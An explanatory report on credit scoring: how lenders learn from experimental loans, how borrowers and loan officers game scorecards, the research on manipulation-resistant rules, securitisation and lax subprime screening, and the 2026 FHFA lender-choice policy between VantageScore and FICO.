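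The lender starts by lending to every category. After each round, it works out the highest repayment rate compatible with each category's results, and continues to lend wherever that rate is above 90.9%. It keeps lending after eight repayments on ten loans, which could easily be bad luck, but stops after 160 repayments on 200 loans, when bad luck is no longer plausible. Under another strategy, Thompson sampling, the lender draws a plausible repayment rate at random for each category and lends if the draw is high enough. This strategy did slightly better in the numerical experiments.

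Some losses are unavoidable. Achab and colleagues prove that any strategy that performs well in all such problems must, over a large number of rounds T, make at least about this many loans to an unprofitable category:

log T / [ p log(p/p*) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p*)) ]

With one applicant per round for 10,000 rounds, the lender needs about 27 loans to learn that a category with a 60% repayment rate falls below the break-even rate, and about 510 to learn this about a category with an 85% rate. The lender loses only 6.5% of the amount lent per loan in the second category, against 34% in the first, but loses more in total, at about 33 loan amounts against nine. Most of the cost of learning therefore comes from applicants who are only slightly unprofitable, often those just below the cut-off.

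In this model, the lender learns the result of each round before the next begins. In practice, a lender that makes 100 loans a month and uses a 12-month label will have made about 1,200 loans before it gets its first complete results. The model also assumes that each category's repayment rate never changes, so a lender would have to resume experimenting after a recession. To learn the effect of the loan terms as well, the lender could treat each combination of category and interest rate as a separate option, but 20 categories at five rates would give it 100 options to test.

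## What happens when borrowers learn what the score rewards?

Random approvals show a lender how applicants' data relate to repayment today. That relationship can weaken once applicants learn which data raise their scores. Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, has worried that people now work so hard on their scores that the scores may no longer indicate the same risk. But some of that work makes people safer borrowers, which benefits the lender.

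### Manipulation and real improvement

Manipulation means changing a recorded input to improve a score without a matching change in the chance of repayment. Suppose Carla owes $4,500 on a credit card with a $5,000 limit. If she pays off $3,000 from her wages, her monthly payments fall, and she has $3,500 of unused credit to draw on if she loses her job. Her score rises, and so does her chance of repaying a new loan. If she instead borrows $3,000 from her sister to pay down the card just before the card company reports her balance, and repays her sister a week later by drawing on the card, her score rises just as much, but she is no more likely to repay a new loan.

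One test is whether the action would make Carla more likely to repay even if no lender could see it. Many actions pass only in part. For example, if paying off a small debt cuts her true risk of default from 10% to 9% but the scorecard's estimate falls to 6%, her score has improved more than it should.

Being added to another person's card account is harder to classify. Suppose Carla's mother has managed a card well for 15 years and adds Carla to it, so the account appears on Carla's record. Carla hasn't repaid anything, so the new entry doesn't make her safer. It may still predict repayment, because a parent who shares a card might also help with a missed instalment. But it predicts repayment only while most people on shared accounts have such a relative. Once strangers sell places on their accounts, lenders can no longer infer family support from the entry, even for applicants who have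 it.

The legal scholar Kesari (2025) describes a borrower who takes out a fixed loan to pay off card debt and then keeps spending lavishly. He considers this gaming, because the borrower's record improves while their financial irresponsibility stays the same. But a lender cares more about repayment than character, and the new loan may help the borrower repay. Moving $8,000 from a card at 24% interest to a loan at 12% saves up to $960 in the first year. If the borrower then runs the card up again, the total debt is larger than before. The lender may need to wait several months to see whether the borrower does this.

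Borrowers can respond to a score by saving money. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for larger digital loans was among the top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts. If the money stays in the account, it helps protect against default. The paper also describes a clear case of fraud, in which a man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's algorithm, took $30,000 in a day and vanished. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary borrowers in Nairobi have also changed SIM cards as one way of coping with their debts.

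### A model of borrowers who respond

Gamba and Hennessy, in *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction*, work out what manipulation does to a scorecard with one input, x, where a higher x means a safer borrower. Their model has five steps:

1. The lender has clean records from borrowers who had no reason to manipulate. Their chance of repayment was F(a + bx), where F(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) in the logistic version, and b is zero or positive.
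2. The lender announces an intercept α and a slope β, and estimates each new borrower's chance of repayment as F(α + β × reported x).
3. It sets an interest rate that would let it break even if this estimate were right.
4. Each borrower can raise the reported x by a fixed amount δ, at a cost that only the borrower knows. Borrowers do so if the interest they save exceeds the cost.
5. The lender re-estimates the coefficients from the new loans.

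If p is the estimated chance of repayment, r the risk-free interest rate and l the share of the loan recovered after a default, the interest rate in the third step is

l + (1 + r − l)/p − 1

This example uses settings close to those in their simulations: a = 0, b = 1, δ = 0.2, l = 0.5 and r = 0, with x between 0 and 1. The interest rate is then 0.5 × e^(−z), where z is the borrower's score, α + β × reported x. Suppose manipulation costs between 0 and 3 cents per dollar borrowed, and the lender announces the old coefficients, α = 0 and β = 1.

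| True x | True chance of repayment | Correct interest rate | Estimate if x is raised by 0.2 | Rate charged | Lender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% | 40.9% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 30.3% | 66.8% | 24.8% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 18.4% | 76.9% | 15.1% | 2.4% |

Manipulation saves the riskiest borrowers 9.1 cents per dollar and the safest 3.3 cents. Both amounts exceed the highest cost of manipulating, so everybody does it, and the lender loses money on every kind of borrower.

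The old coefficients fail in this way whenever the slope b is above zero. A positive slope gives at least some borrowers a reason to raise x, so the old formula now predicts more repayment than the lender gets. When a logistic regression is fitted to the new loans, its average predicted repayment rate must equal the share that were repaid, so the intercept, the slope or both must fall.

If b is zero, x doesn't predict repayment before or after borrowers manipulate it, so re-estimating the model gives the same coefficients, a and zero.

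Gamba and Hennessy look for a stable model, whose coefficients don't change when the lender re-estimates them on the borrowers who responded to them. If b is above zero, a stable model must have a lower intercept or a lower slope than the clean data gave. Its slope can't be zero, because then nobody would manipulate, the data would be clean again, and re-estimation would return the original positive slope. In the model, a measure that people game therefore still carries information, and a lender that dropped it would predict defaults less well. This counts against Kesari's claim that a measure loses its causal link to the underlying trait once people can game it.

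### When the lender wants everybody to manipulate

In the example, the lender re-estimates the model and gets an intercept of −0.2 and a slope of 1. A borrower with a true x of 0.5 reports 0.7, gets a score of −0.2 + 0.7 = 0.5, and pays the correct rate of 30.3%. Every other borrower also pays the correct rate, because they have all added 0.2 and the lender has subtracted it. In general, the intercept falls from a to a − bδ.

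Borrowers keep manipulating because an honest report now costs them money. Someone who truthfully reported an x of 0.5 would get a score of 0.3 and pay 37.0% interest. The lender predicts defaults as accurately as it did with clean data. Borrowers pay the same interest as they would if manipulation were impossible, plus the cost of manipulating.

The lender does worse if only some borrowers manipulate. Suppose half do, at every level of x. A reported 0.7 may then come from an honest borrower with a 66.8% chance of repaying or from a manipulator with a 62.2% chance. The lender can't tell them apart, even by changing the intercept, so it has to treat both as having a chance of about 64.5%.

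This is why a lender that can commit to its coefficients in advance may prefer more manipulation. Gamba and Hennessy find that when x predicts repayment strongly, the lender's best slope can be above b, because a steeper slope makes manipulation worthwhile for more borrowers. Once nearly everyone manipulates, the lender lowers the intercept. When x predicts repayment only weakly, the best slope is below b, so that few borrowers manipulate.

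The result depends on borrowers being able to manipulate x only by a fixed amount. Gamba and Hennessy also examine a version in which borrowers choose how far to raise x and each further increase costs more. In that version, the lender gains almost nothing from committing to its coefficients, and accuracy falls steadily as b rises. Real borrowers also differ more than the fixed-amount version allows. Some don't know the trick and others refuse to use it, so a lender is unlikely to get everyone to manipulate.

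The simulations also suggest that the lender's main mistake would be to keep its old coefficients. When the manipulation has a fixed size, re-estimating them leaves the log loss per borrower less than 0.0001 higher than it would be with clean data. In the worked example, keeping the old coefficients adds about 0.005. But real lenders re-estimate slowly, and their scorecards have many inputs that borrowers can change.

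### When retraining goes round in circles

Retraining can also fail altogether. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a decision rule with three inputs. The most predictive input was also the easiest to manipulate. The first rule put most of its weight on that input, so people manipulated it heavily. It predicted almost nothing in the new data, so the second rule gave it a weight close to zero. People then stopped manipulating it, it became predictive again, and the third rule was almost identical to the first.

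In each round, the rule fitted its training data well but failed when people responded to it. The first rule's average squared error was 0.25 in training and about 4,200 in use. A rule that anticipated manipulation had an error of about 7 in both. The settings were chosen to show how badly retraining can go, so the numbers don't estimate what would happen to a lender. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the work, reports a similar simulation in which retraining on the data from all previous rounds eventually settled down, but this took about a thousand rounds, too many for a lender that replaces its scorecard every three years.

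### Giving the data less weight

Many modern scorecards use penalised regression, which keeps the weights small so that the model doesn't fit quirks of its training data. Hennessy and Goodhart show that this also limits manipulation. Suppose people gain one unit for each unit added to their prediction, and raising input j by an amount m costs them cm²/2. They will raise it by βⱼ/c, where βⱼ is its weight. Together, these changes inflate each prediction by

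(β₁² + β₂² + … + β_J²)/c

With weights of 4 and 3 and c = 10, people raise the inputs by 0.4 and 0.3, and the prediction rises by 2.5. Halving both weights cuts the rise to 0.625, because it is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Ridge regression, a common kind of penalised regression, limits this sum. Lasso regression limits the sum of the weights' absolute values, which corresponds to the inflation when manipulation is easy up to a point and then extremely difficult.

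A lender can remove the inflation without the penalty, though. If everybody's predictions rise by 2.5, it can subtract 2.5 from the intercept and leave the weights alone. If the difficulty of manipulation depends on the percentage by which people change an input, those with higher values add more, and the weights have to come down instead. In Hennessy and Goodhart's general procedure, the lender works out how past borrowers would have manipulated their data under each candidate set of weights, then chooses the weights that predict best on the altered data.

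After this correction, people still put effort into manipulation that gains them nothing, 1.25 units each in the example. A lender that cares only about accuracy ignores this effort, so it penalises large weights less than would be best for everyone together. Averaging different models reduces the wasted effort. Suppose one model puts a weight of 4 on the first input and none on the second, while another does the reverse. Either model alone leads each person to put 0.8 units of effort into manipulation, but their average, with a weight of 2 on each input, leads them to put in only 0.4.

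These corrections assume that the lender knows how hard it is to manipulate the data and that it is equally hard for everyone. In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik study people who differ in how easily they can manipulate, so a high value may indicate a good borrower or a skilled manipulator. In their model, the decision-maker should always give the data less weight than a regression would. People then have less reason to manipulate, which makes the data more informative.

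But once the data are cleaner, the lender has an incentive to raise the weight again. A lender with no competitors might resist, but in a competitive market a rival could use the larger weight to identify good borrowers and offer them lower rates, until every lender had returned to it. Frankel and Kartik cite credit scoring as an example of such a market, and ask whether government policy or even collusion between lenders could make decisions more accurate.

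Their advice to weaken the response seems to suit most lenders better than steepening the slope, because borrowers differ in how well they can manipulate. But an ordinary penalty is a crude way to follow that advice. In another simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, the lasso dropped an input that was hard to manipulate and kept one that was easy to manipulate, because the latter was more predictive in clean data.

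### Collecting less data

A lender can also weaken its response by collecting less information. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) models a lender that can examine a borrower's digital profile, such as the type of phone and the apps on it. iPhone owners tend to default less than Android owners, so a risky borrower might apply on a friend's iPhone.

More data help the lender tell safe borrowers from risky ones, so it can offer a lower interest rate to people whose profiles look safe. That lower rate also gives risky borrowers a reason to fake a safe profile. As the lender collects more data, faking becomes more worthwhile and profiles become less reliable. If faking is easy and loans to risky borrowers lose money on average, the lender earns the most by collecting less data than it could, even though extra data cost it nothing.

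The lender benefits from this limit only if borrowers can see it. If they can't, the lender always gains by collecting a little more data than they expect. Borrowers anticipate this, and the lender ends up using all the data it can get. A rule that makes lenders disclose how much data they collect can therefore raise profits by letting them commit to using less. Borrowers as a group also prefer some data collection to none, because safe borrowers get better terms.

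The model has only one lender, so it leaves out the competition that worries Frankel and Kartik. It also deals with disclosing how much data a lender uses, which a lender could do without publishing the weight on each item.

### An experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a manipulation-resistant rule on people who had money at stake. They recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants with similar data. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them.

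In some weeks, participants received a payment that didn't depend on what they did, to show how they normally used their phones. In others, the app offered a randomly chosen reward for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings (about 3 US cents) for each text sent. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change. Rewards affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as the number of people they called during working hours. People at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate their behaviour found doing so twice as easy as those at the 10th.

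The researchers used these costs to build rules that accounted for manipulation, and compared them with ordinary lasso rules. In the final stage, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it predicted, for example, that they had a high income. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for trying different numbers of calls and texts.

The standard rule for income paid about 0.6 shillings for each outgoing call and deducted about 0.4 for each text sent. The resistant rule paid nearly as much for calls but deducted only 0.1 for a text, because texts were so easy to change. Averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to predict, the typical errors in the payments were:

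| | Standard rule | Resistant rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks without incentives | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Incentives, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Incentives, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The resistant rule was slightly less accurate than the standard rule without incentives, but clearly more accurate when the formula was disclosed. With disclosure, the standard rule's error was 23% higher than when it was secret, while the resistant rule's error was 9.3% above that same baseline. For income alone, the differences between the two rules were small enough that they could be due to chance.

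The experiment resembles digital lending in its data and its stakes, since the average payments were close in size to a typical small digital loan in Kenya at the time. It differs in other ways that matter to a lender:

- Nobody had to repay anything. People couldn't change their income by sending fewer texts, whereas a borrower who saves more to impress a lender may really become safer.
- The predictions were weak. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, and the typical errors were about as large as the average payment.
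- Payments rose gradually with the prediction. A lender with a cut-off gives applicants just below it a strong reason to manipulate and those far above it none.
- Each rule used at most three behaviours, so that people could follow it on a small screen. A scorecard may use dozens of inputs.

The experiment therefore supports the method better than it supports any estimate of a lender's gain. A lender could adopt the method without observing each applicant for months. In an online appendix published in 2026, Björkegren and colleagues report that a single week of incentives per person gave similar cost estimates on average, although individual estimates from such small samples varied a lot. Asking people what they would change was a less reliable shortcut. According to the researchers' model, a rule for income based on those answers would achieve about 80% of the reduction in error, but a rule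 for intelligence would achieve none.

Neither this experiment nor the theoretical models measure how much people manipulate actual credit scores. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* reports that a quick search found over 50,000 websites with the phrase "hack your credit score". That suggests plenty of interest, but it doesn't show how many readers succeeded or whether they later defaulted. Measuring manipulation is hard because a lender would need to separate people who changed only their records from people who became safer, and scores rise in both groups. Brokers and loan officers can also alter applications, and they may have their own reasons to do so.

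### Secrecy and its costs

Lenders often respond to manipulation by keeping their formulas secret and retraining them from time to time. Secrecy worked during the Kenyan experiment. When participants didn't know the formula, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they did. But participants had only a week at a time. Real applicants can experiment repeatedly, as the man with 30 SIM cards did to defeat a secret algorithm, and they can also compare results and buy advice.

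Secrecy also keeps borrowers from learning how to improve. If Carla is refused a loan and doesn't know that her card balance was the reason, she may spend a year saving for a deposit instead of paying down the card. She also can't easily tell whether the lender relied on an error in her records.

Applicants who are good with technology or can pay for advice find out more than others about what the score rewards. In Gamba and Hennessy's model, the lender is worse off when half the applicants know this than when all of them do, because it can no longer undo the manipulation by lowering the intercept. Honest applicants suffer too, since the lender marks down everyone with a given record to allow for those who have inflated theirs.

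Regulated lenders can't rely entirely on secrecy. European data protection law requires organisations to give people meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. Fair Isaac, the company behind the FICO score, has acknowledged that in regulated markets lenders must be able to trace and explain how each variable affects a score.

The case for secrecy is weakest for inputs such as paying on time and reducing debt, because borrowers can usually improve them only by doing something the lender wants. Secrecy is more useful for inputs that people can fake easily, such as the type of phone, but these also lose their value fastest once borrowers learn the formula. Lenders may do better to give them less weight from the start. In the Kenyan experiment, giving them less weight added 8 cents to the typical error when nobody had a reason to manipulate the inputs, and removed 51 cents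 when people had a reason and knew the formula.

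## What happens when loan sellers and loan officers are rewarded by the score?

Loan sellers and loan officers who are rewarded by the score are less careful about anything it leaves out, and some change the data that go into it. Many lenders sell their loans to investors, who pay according to hard information, meaning facts they can check, such as a credit score, a tax return or the loan-to-value ratio (LTV), which is the loan as a percentage of the home's value. A loan officer may also have soft information that can't be proved to investors, such as a suspicion that an applicant is about to lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A lender that sells its loans has less reason to act on such suspicions than one that keeps them, because investors bear most of the losses.

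### Why a lender stops interviewing

*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) models a lender that gets hard information for free but pays for soft information. The lender sells a fixed share of its loans, picked at random, to investors who compete and so pay what they expect each loan to be worth. Investors see the hard information and the interest rate, but not whether the lender collected soft information.

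Suppose 100 applicants have the same credit score and loan-to-value ratio, but 80 are safer and 20 are riskier. A $500 interview reveals which group an applicant belongs to. A repaid loan earns the lender $6,000, and a default costs it $40,000.

| | Chance of default | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 safer applicants | 5% | $3,700 |
| The 20 riskier applicants | 40% | −$12,400 |
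| All 100 | 12% | $480 |

A lender that keeps every loan should interview everybody, because the interviews cost $50,000 and save it $248,000. Now suppose it sells a share α of its loans to investors who trust it to interview, and who therefore pay $3,700 more than the amount lent. A loan to a riskier applicant then brings the lender, on average,

α × $3,700 − (1 − α) × $12,400

Avoiding 20 of these loans is worth the cost of the interviews only if α is below about 61%. Above that, the lender would gain by skipping the interviews, so investors have no reason to trust it to do them. Above about 77%, the lender skips them even if investors pay only the $480 that an unscreened loan is worth. It then lends to all 100 applicants, and the default rate for people with this score rises from 5% to 12%. Rajan and colleagues prove that their model has two thresholds of this kind.

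In the model, investors know how the lender will behave and pay accordingly. But anyone who estimated the default rate from the lender's old loans would still expect 5%.

Soft information matters less for applicants with very good hard information, since an interview would rarely change the decision. The model therefore predicts that as lenders sell more loans,

- interest rates will follow credit scores and LTVs more closely;
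- people with the same low score will pay more similar rates;
- a default model fitted to earlier loans will predict too few defaults, mainly at low scores and high LTVs.

### Interest rates that followed the score

The American subprime mortgage market was a good place to test this. In 1997, lenders securitised about 30% of new subprime mortgages, meaning they sold them to be bundled into tradable securities. By 2006 the share was almost 85%. Rajan and colleagues used data on 2.9 million securitised home-purchase loans from 1997 to 2006.

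Borrowers' FICO scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997, 14% in 2000, 32% in 2003 and almost 50% in 2006. Interest rates also became more alike among people with the same score. The standard deviation of these rates fell by about 0.15 percentage points a year at scores of 500–599, but by only 0.05 at higher scores, where soft information should matter less.

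Rajan and colleagues accept that lenders might have relied more on FICO scores partly because the scores had improved, as credit bureaus gathered more data on subprime borrowers. But better scores wouldn't explain why a default model began to predict too few defaults.

These figures come from the 2009 version of the study. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), reports the same pattern and adds that the interest rate became a worse predictor of default. This fits the theory. When lenders used soft information to set rates, investors could learn something from a high rate that they couldn't learn from the score. Once lenders set rates from the score and the LTV, the rate added little to what investors already knew.

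### The default model that failed

Rajan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 267,511 loans from 1997–2000, when lenders securitised about 35% of subprime mortgages. It predicted default within 24 months from the FICO score, LTV, interest rate, type of loan and level of documentation. They then applied the same weights to later loans. Subtracting their average errors from the actual default rates gives the model's predictions:

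| Year of loan | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The loans appeared to be getting safer by the model's measures. The average FICO score rose from 603 in 2000 to 639 in 2004, and predicted defaults fell by half between 2001 and 2004, but actual defaults fell only slightly. As the theory predicts, the errors were largest for loans with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios. Among 2006 loans, a score 70 points lower was associated with an error about 8 percentage points larger, and a loan-to-value ratio 10 points higher with an error about 2 percentage points larger.

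Rajan and colleagues ran a placebo test on low-documentation loans, for which the borrower hadn't proved an income. They fitted one model to loans from 1997–98 and another to loans from 1997–99, then used each to predict defaults on the following year's loans. If lenders' incentives hadn't changed yet, the models should have predicted defaults accurately. The average errors were 0.9 percentage points for 1999 and 1.0 for 2000, neither clearly different from zero.

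Some of the error in the table may come from falling market rates. The model treats a high interest rate as a sign of a risky borrower, but rates on all mortgages fell sharply after 2000. With the model's weight for fully documented loans, a general fall of two percentage points cuts the predicted odds of default by 37%. Lower payments probably reduced the actual odds by much less. The placebo test can't rule out this source of error, because market rates rose in 1999 and 2000.

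A comparison between kinds of loan is stronger evidence. Borrowers with full documentation prove their job, income and assets, which leaves less for soft information to add. Rajan and colleagues fitted separate models for full-documentation and low-documentation loans, updating each one every year. The two models' errors were almost the same for 2001 and 2002 loans, but by 2006 they were 20.1 percentage points for low documentation and 9.8 for full documentation. Market rates fell for both groups. The two kinds of loan were also common in largely the same ZIP codes, so local job losses or house prices can't easily explain the gap, unless they hit people without proof of income harder.

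### Falling house prices

Falling house prices don't seem to explain all the defaults the model missed. Borrowers who can't pay can usually sell the house and clear the debt while prices are rising, but not once the house is worth less than they owe. Rajan and colleagues point out that the national house price index didn't drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007. Loans made in 2004 or before therefore went through their first 24 months without such a fall, yet the model still missed more than half of the defaults on 2004 loans.

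For later loans, they added the change in house prices in the borrower's state over the two years after the loan. No forecaster could have known this figure in advance, so including it lets the model attribute more of the defaults to house prices than a real forecast could. They also refitted the model each year on all the loans made up to then. About half of the average error remained after these changes. It fell from 8.3 to 4.9 percentage points for 2005 loans, and from 15.1 to 6.1 for 2006 loans.

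The remaining half may not all come from lenders neglecting soft information. State averages hide neighbourhoods where prices fell much further. The model also learned the effect of house prices mostly from years when they rose, so it had to extrapolate when they fell. This is the extremal problem again. House prices and careless lending may have made each other worse, as Rajan and colleagues acknowledge.

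They considered two other explanations. First, selling loans gave lenders cheaper funds, which could have made riskier borrowers profitable to serve. But lenders would then have charged those borrowers more, so the range of rates at the same score should have widened, and it narrowed. Second, borrowers might have inflated their scores before applying. Their scores should then have dropped soon afterwards, especially among people with low scores, but in a separate dataset such drops were more common among people with high scores.

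The larger weakness is that the evidence is mainly a trend over time. The study has no figures for the share of loans each lender sold, and its main dataset contains only loans that investors had bought. Some of the other changes in American housing between 1997 and 2006 could have had the most effect on borrowers with low scores and little documentation. Default models have also failed in periods with almost no private securitisation, so loan sales can't be the only cause of such failures.

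Investors and rating agencies seem to have noticed little of this at the time. The safest securities backed by a pool of mortgages are protected by a cushion of other investors' money, which absorbs the first losses. Rajan and colleagues found that this cushion was hardly any larger for the pools on which the old model erred most. In November 2007, when investors already held most of the loans made without documentation, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predictions of default on such loans by about 60%.

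More data of the same kind wouldn't have prevented the error. A longer history would have included more loans from the years when lenders still interviewed people, which would have made the new loans look even safer.

### The dispute over a score of 620

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) offers a sharper test by comparing loans made at the same time to nearly identical borrowers. By a rule of thumb in the subprime market, lenders could sell loans more easily if the borrower's FICO score was at least 620. Among securitised loans with low documentation, those just above 620 defaulted about 10–25% more often than those just below, even though borrowers with higher scores should be very slightly less likely to default. If 10% of the loans at 619 defaulted, for example, 11–12.5% of those at 621 would.

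Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders examined applicants below 620 more carefully because they might have to keep those loans. The researchers found no such jump in defaults among fully documented loans, where there was less soft information to neglect.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept that lenders were more careful below 620 but dispute the reason. In the 1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, issued underwriting guidelines telling lenders to look harder at applicants below that score. Lenders adopted this rule whether or not they meant to sell the loan. A rule like this makes sense even for a lender that keeps all its loans, because extra checks cost about the same for every applicant but prevent more losses among risky ones. A lender may reasonably skip them above some score, and defaults will then jump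 at that score.

If easier sales caused the carelessness, the share of loans sold should jump at 620 wherever defaults do. Bubb and Kaufman found that defaults jumped without a matching jump in sales, which fits the underwriting rule explanation better. Keys, Seru and Vig answered an earlier version of the argument in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012). They reported that for subprime loans with low documentation, both the number of loans sold and the speed of sale differed at the threshold. A lender that expects to hold a loan for longer has more reason to worry about an early default.

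Because of this objection, the jump at 620 can't by itself prove that loan sales made lenders careless, but the objection does less to weaken the case for a Goodhart effect. Under both explanations, lenders used 620 to decide how closely to examine applicants, and as a result borrowers who scored 621 were more likely to default than those who scored 619. Ranking these borrowers by score alone would have put them in the wrong order.

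### Loan officers who try again

A bank can have a similar problem without selling any loans, because it relies on its own staff to enter the data. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) studied a bank that used an internal rating to decide on loans. Loan officers entered each applicant's details, the system calculated the rating, and the officers earned more if they made more loans.

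When an applicant failed, some officers re-entered the details with different values until the rating passed. They did this more often for applicants close to the cut-off, and their behaviour shifted when the bank moved the cut-off. Applicants who needed more attempts were more likely to default.

Some second attempts are honest corrections, made because an officer mistyped a salary or the applicant came back with a missing payslip. If all extra attempts were like this, they would make the data more accurate, and we would have little reason to expect them to predict default. Their link to default suggests that many officers were looking for figures that would pass.

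Loan officers could do harm without inventing any figures. Suppose reasonable estimates of Carla's household spending differ, giving her scores that average 630 with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the cut-off is 640, she has a 16% chance of passing on one estimate. If the officer can try three independent estimates, each defensible on its own, and keep the one that gives the highest score, her chance rises to 40%. With five estimates, it rises to 58%.

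If the bank stores only the final entry, it will build its next scorecard from these flattering figures. Applicants whose officers entered an honest first estimate will look no better than applicants whose officers tried five times. Storing every attempt would help, since repeated attempts are a warning sign. But officers who know the bank counts attempts can learn from earlier cases which figures pass, and enter those straight away. Paying officers partly by how their loans perform would weaken their motive to adjust the figures, although the bank would have to wait a year or more to find out how much to pay.

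A salary is hard information only if somebody checks the payslip, and an officer paid by volume has little reason to check it thoroughly. This limits what a lender can gain by replacing its officers' judgement with hard information.

### Two credit scores and one price list

American mortgage lenders can now improve a borrower's score without changing any data, by choosing which company's score to use. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge upfront fees that depend partly on the borrower's credit score, which for decades was a version of the FICO score called Classic FICO. Their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), has opened the market to VantageScore 4.0, which belongs to a company created by the three big credit bureaus.

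The agency first planned to require lenders to deliver two new scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T, with every loan, according to the ABA Banking Journal. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would then have seen both, so lenders would have gained nothing by preferring one. Under the later "lender choice" policy, the lender picks which score to deliver.

In April 2026 the agency announced a limited rollout to 21 approved lenders, according to MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption*. On 4 September it opened VantageScore to every lender that sells to the two companies, as Once (2026) reported in *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*. Until 1 October, lenders had to subtract 20 points from a VantageScore before looking up the fee. Now both scores go into the same price list unadjusted, as Bolivar (2026) explains in *Pulte targets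 FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*.

The two scores can be far apart. An executive at United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a FICO score of 642 but a VantageScore of 708. Under the old rule the 708 would have counted as 688, and it now counts in full. These examples come from a lender with an interest in the new score, so they don't show how large the usual gap is or which score predicts default more accurately.

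Even two equally good scores become misleading if lenders always deliver the higher one. Suppose each score equals the borrower's true quality plus an independent error, averaging zero, with a standard deviation of σ. The higher of the two overstates true quality by an average of

σ / √π

which is about 17 points if σ is 30. If every lender did this, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could subtract 17 points and lose nothing. They would even have a slightly more accurate measure than either score alone, because the higher of two scores varies less around its average. But some lenders will use one score for everybody and others will compare, and a buyer who sees only one score can't tell which kind of lender sent it. The same difficulty arises when only some borrowers manipulate their data.

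### How much lenders are choosing

*VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports the company's own figures, which show the new score's share of newly securitised mortgages rising from 5% in September to more than 20% in October. The value of these loans rose from $3.5 billion to $9.56 billion while the whole market shrank by 29%. The 5% figure is hard to reconcile with Bolivar's report that the score had accounted for more than 9% during the limited rollout.

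The jump came in the month the 20-point deduction ended, as one would expect if lenders wanted the lower fee. But it also came just after the agency admitted all lenders, and some of them may simply want a cheaper score. FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, accuses FICO of raising its price by 1,800% since 2020.

Other evidence is also indirect. Fannie Mae says that 37% of the conventional applications created in its underwriting software in September included a VantageScore, much more than the score's share of loans sold that month. Lenders may be ordering both scores and often delivering the FICO, or most of those applications may not yet have turned into loans. Rocket Mortgage, which is making VantageScore its preferred model for loans it sells directly to consumers, puts the average saving at closing at $1,600 for borrowers who paid less because of the score, but that average leaves out everyone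 who saved nothing. None of these figures shows how often lenders compared the two scores and delivered the higher one, or whether the borrowers on those loans default more.

Some buyers have protected themselves. Pennymac, which buys loans from smaller lenders, requires both scores when a loan it buys uses VantageScore, so it can at least see the gap between them. Private investors have been warier than Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Nunes (2026) reported in *As new credit score models hit RMBS, investors want performance data* that the rating agency Fitch would rate a mortgage pool if loans with alternative scores made up no more than 10% of it.

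Clifford Rossi, a specialist in credit risk, warns in *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice* (2026) that letting lenders choose between scores may leave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with riskier loans than the scores suggest, and that they may raise their fees in response. His analysis of 200,000 loans suggests that higher fees would push borrowers with scores of 660–740 towards government-insured loans and those above 760 towards private investors. Rossi wrote this opinion piece in June, before the single price list, and forecast what lenders would do instead of measuring what they did. The basic worry follows arithmetically from picking the higher score, but the size of the problem depends on how many lenders compare scores.

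Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released past scores under the new models for loans from about 2013 to 2025, according to Nunes (2026) in *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac release FICO 10T credit score data*. An analyst can use these records to work out how much riskier borrowers at a given score would look if lenders had always picked the higher score. But lenders had no such choice in those years, so the records don't show how lenders behave now that they can choose. Sinnock (2026), in *BofA*, reports that Bank of America advises investors to supplement their models of late payment with the two companies' internal risk scores, which lenders don't get to choose between.

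Lenders' choice of scores will soon change again. On 24 November the agency published a timetable for FICO 10T, with full adoption targeted for September 2028, as Once (2026) reported in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*. Classic FICO is to be retired, and lenders will choose between FICO 10T and VantageScore. The first loans under the single price list date from October 2026, so two full years of default data on them won't exist until October 2028, a month after the target.

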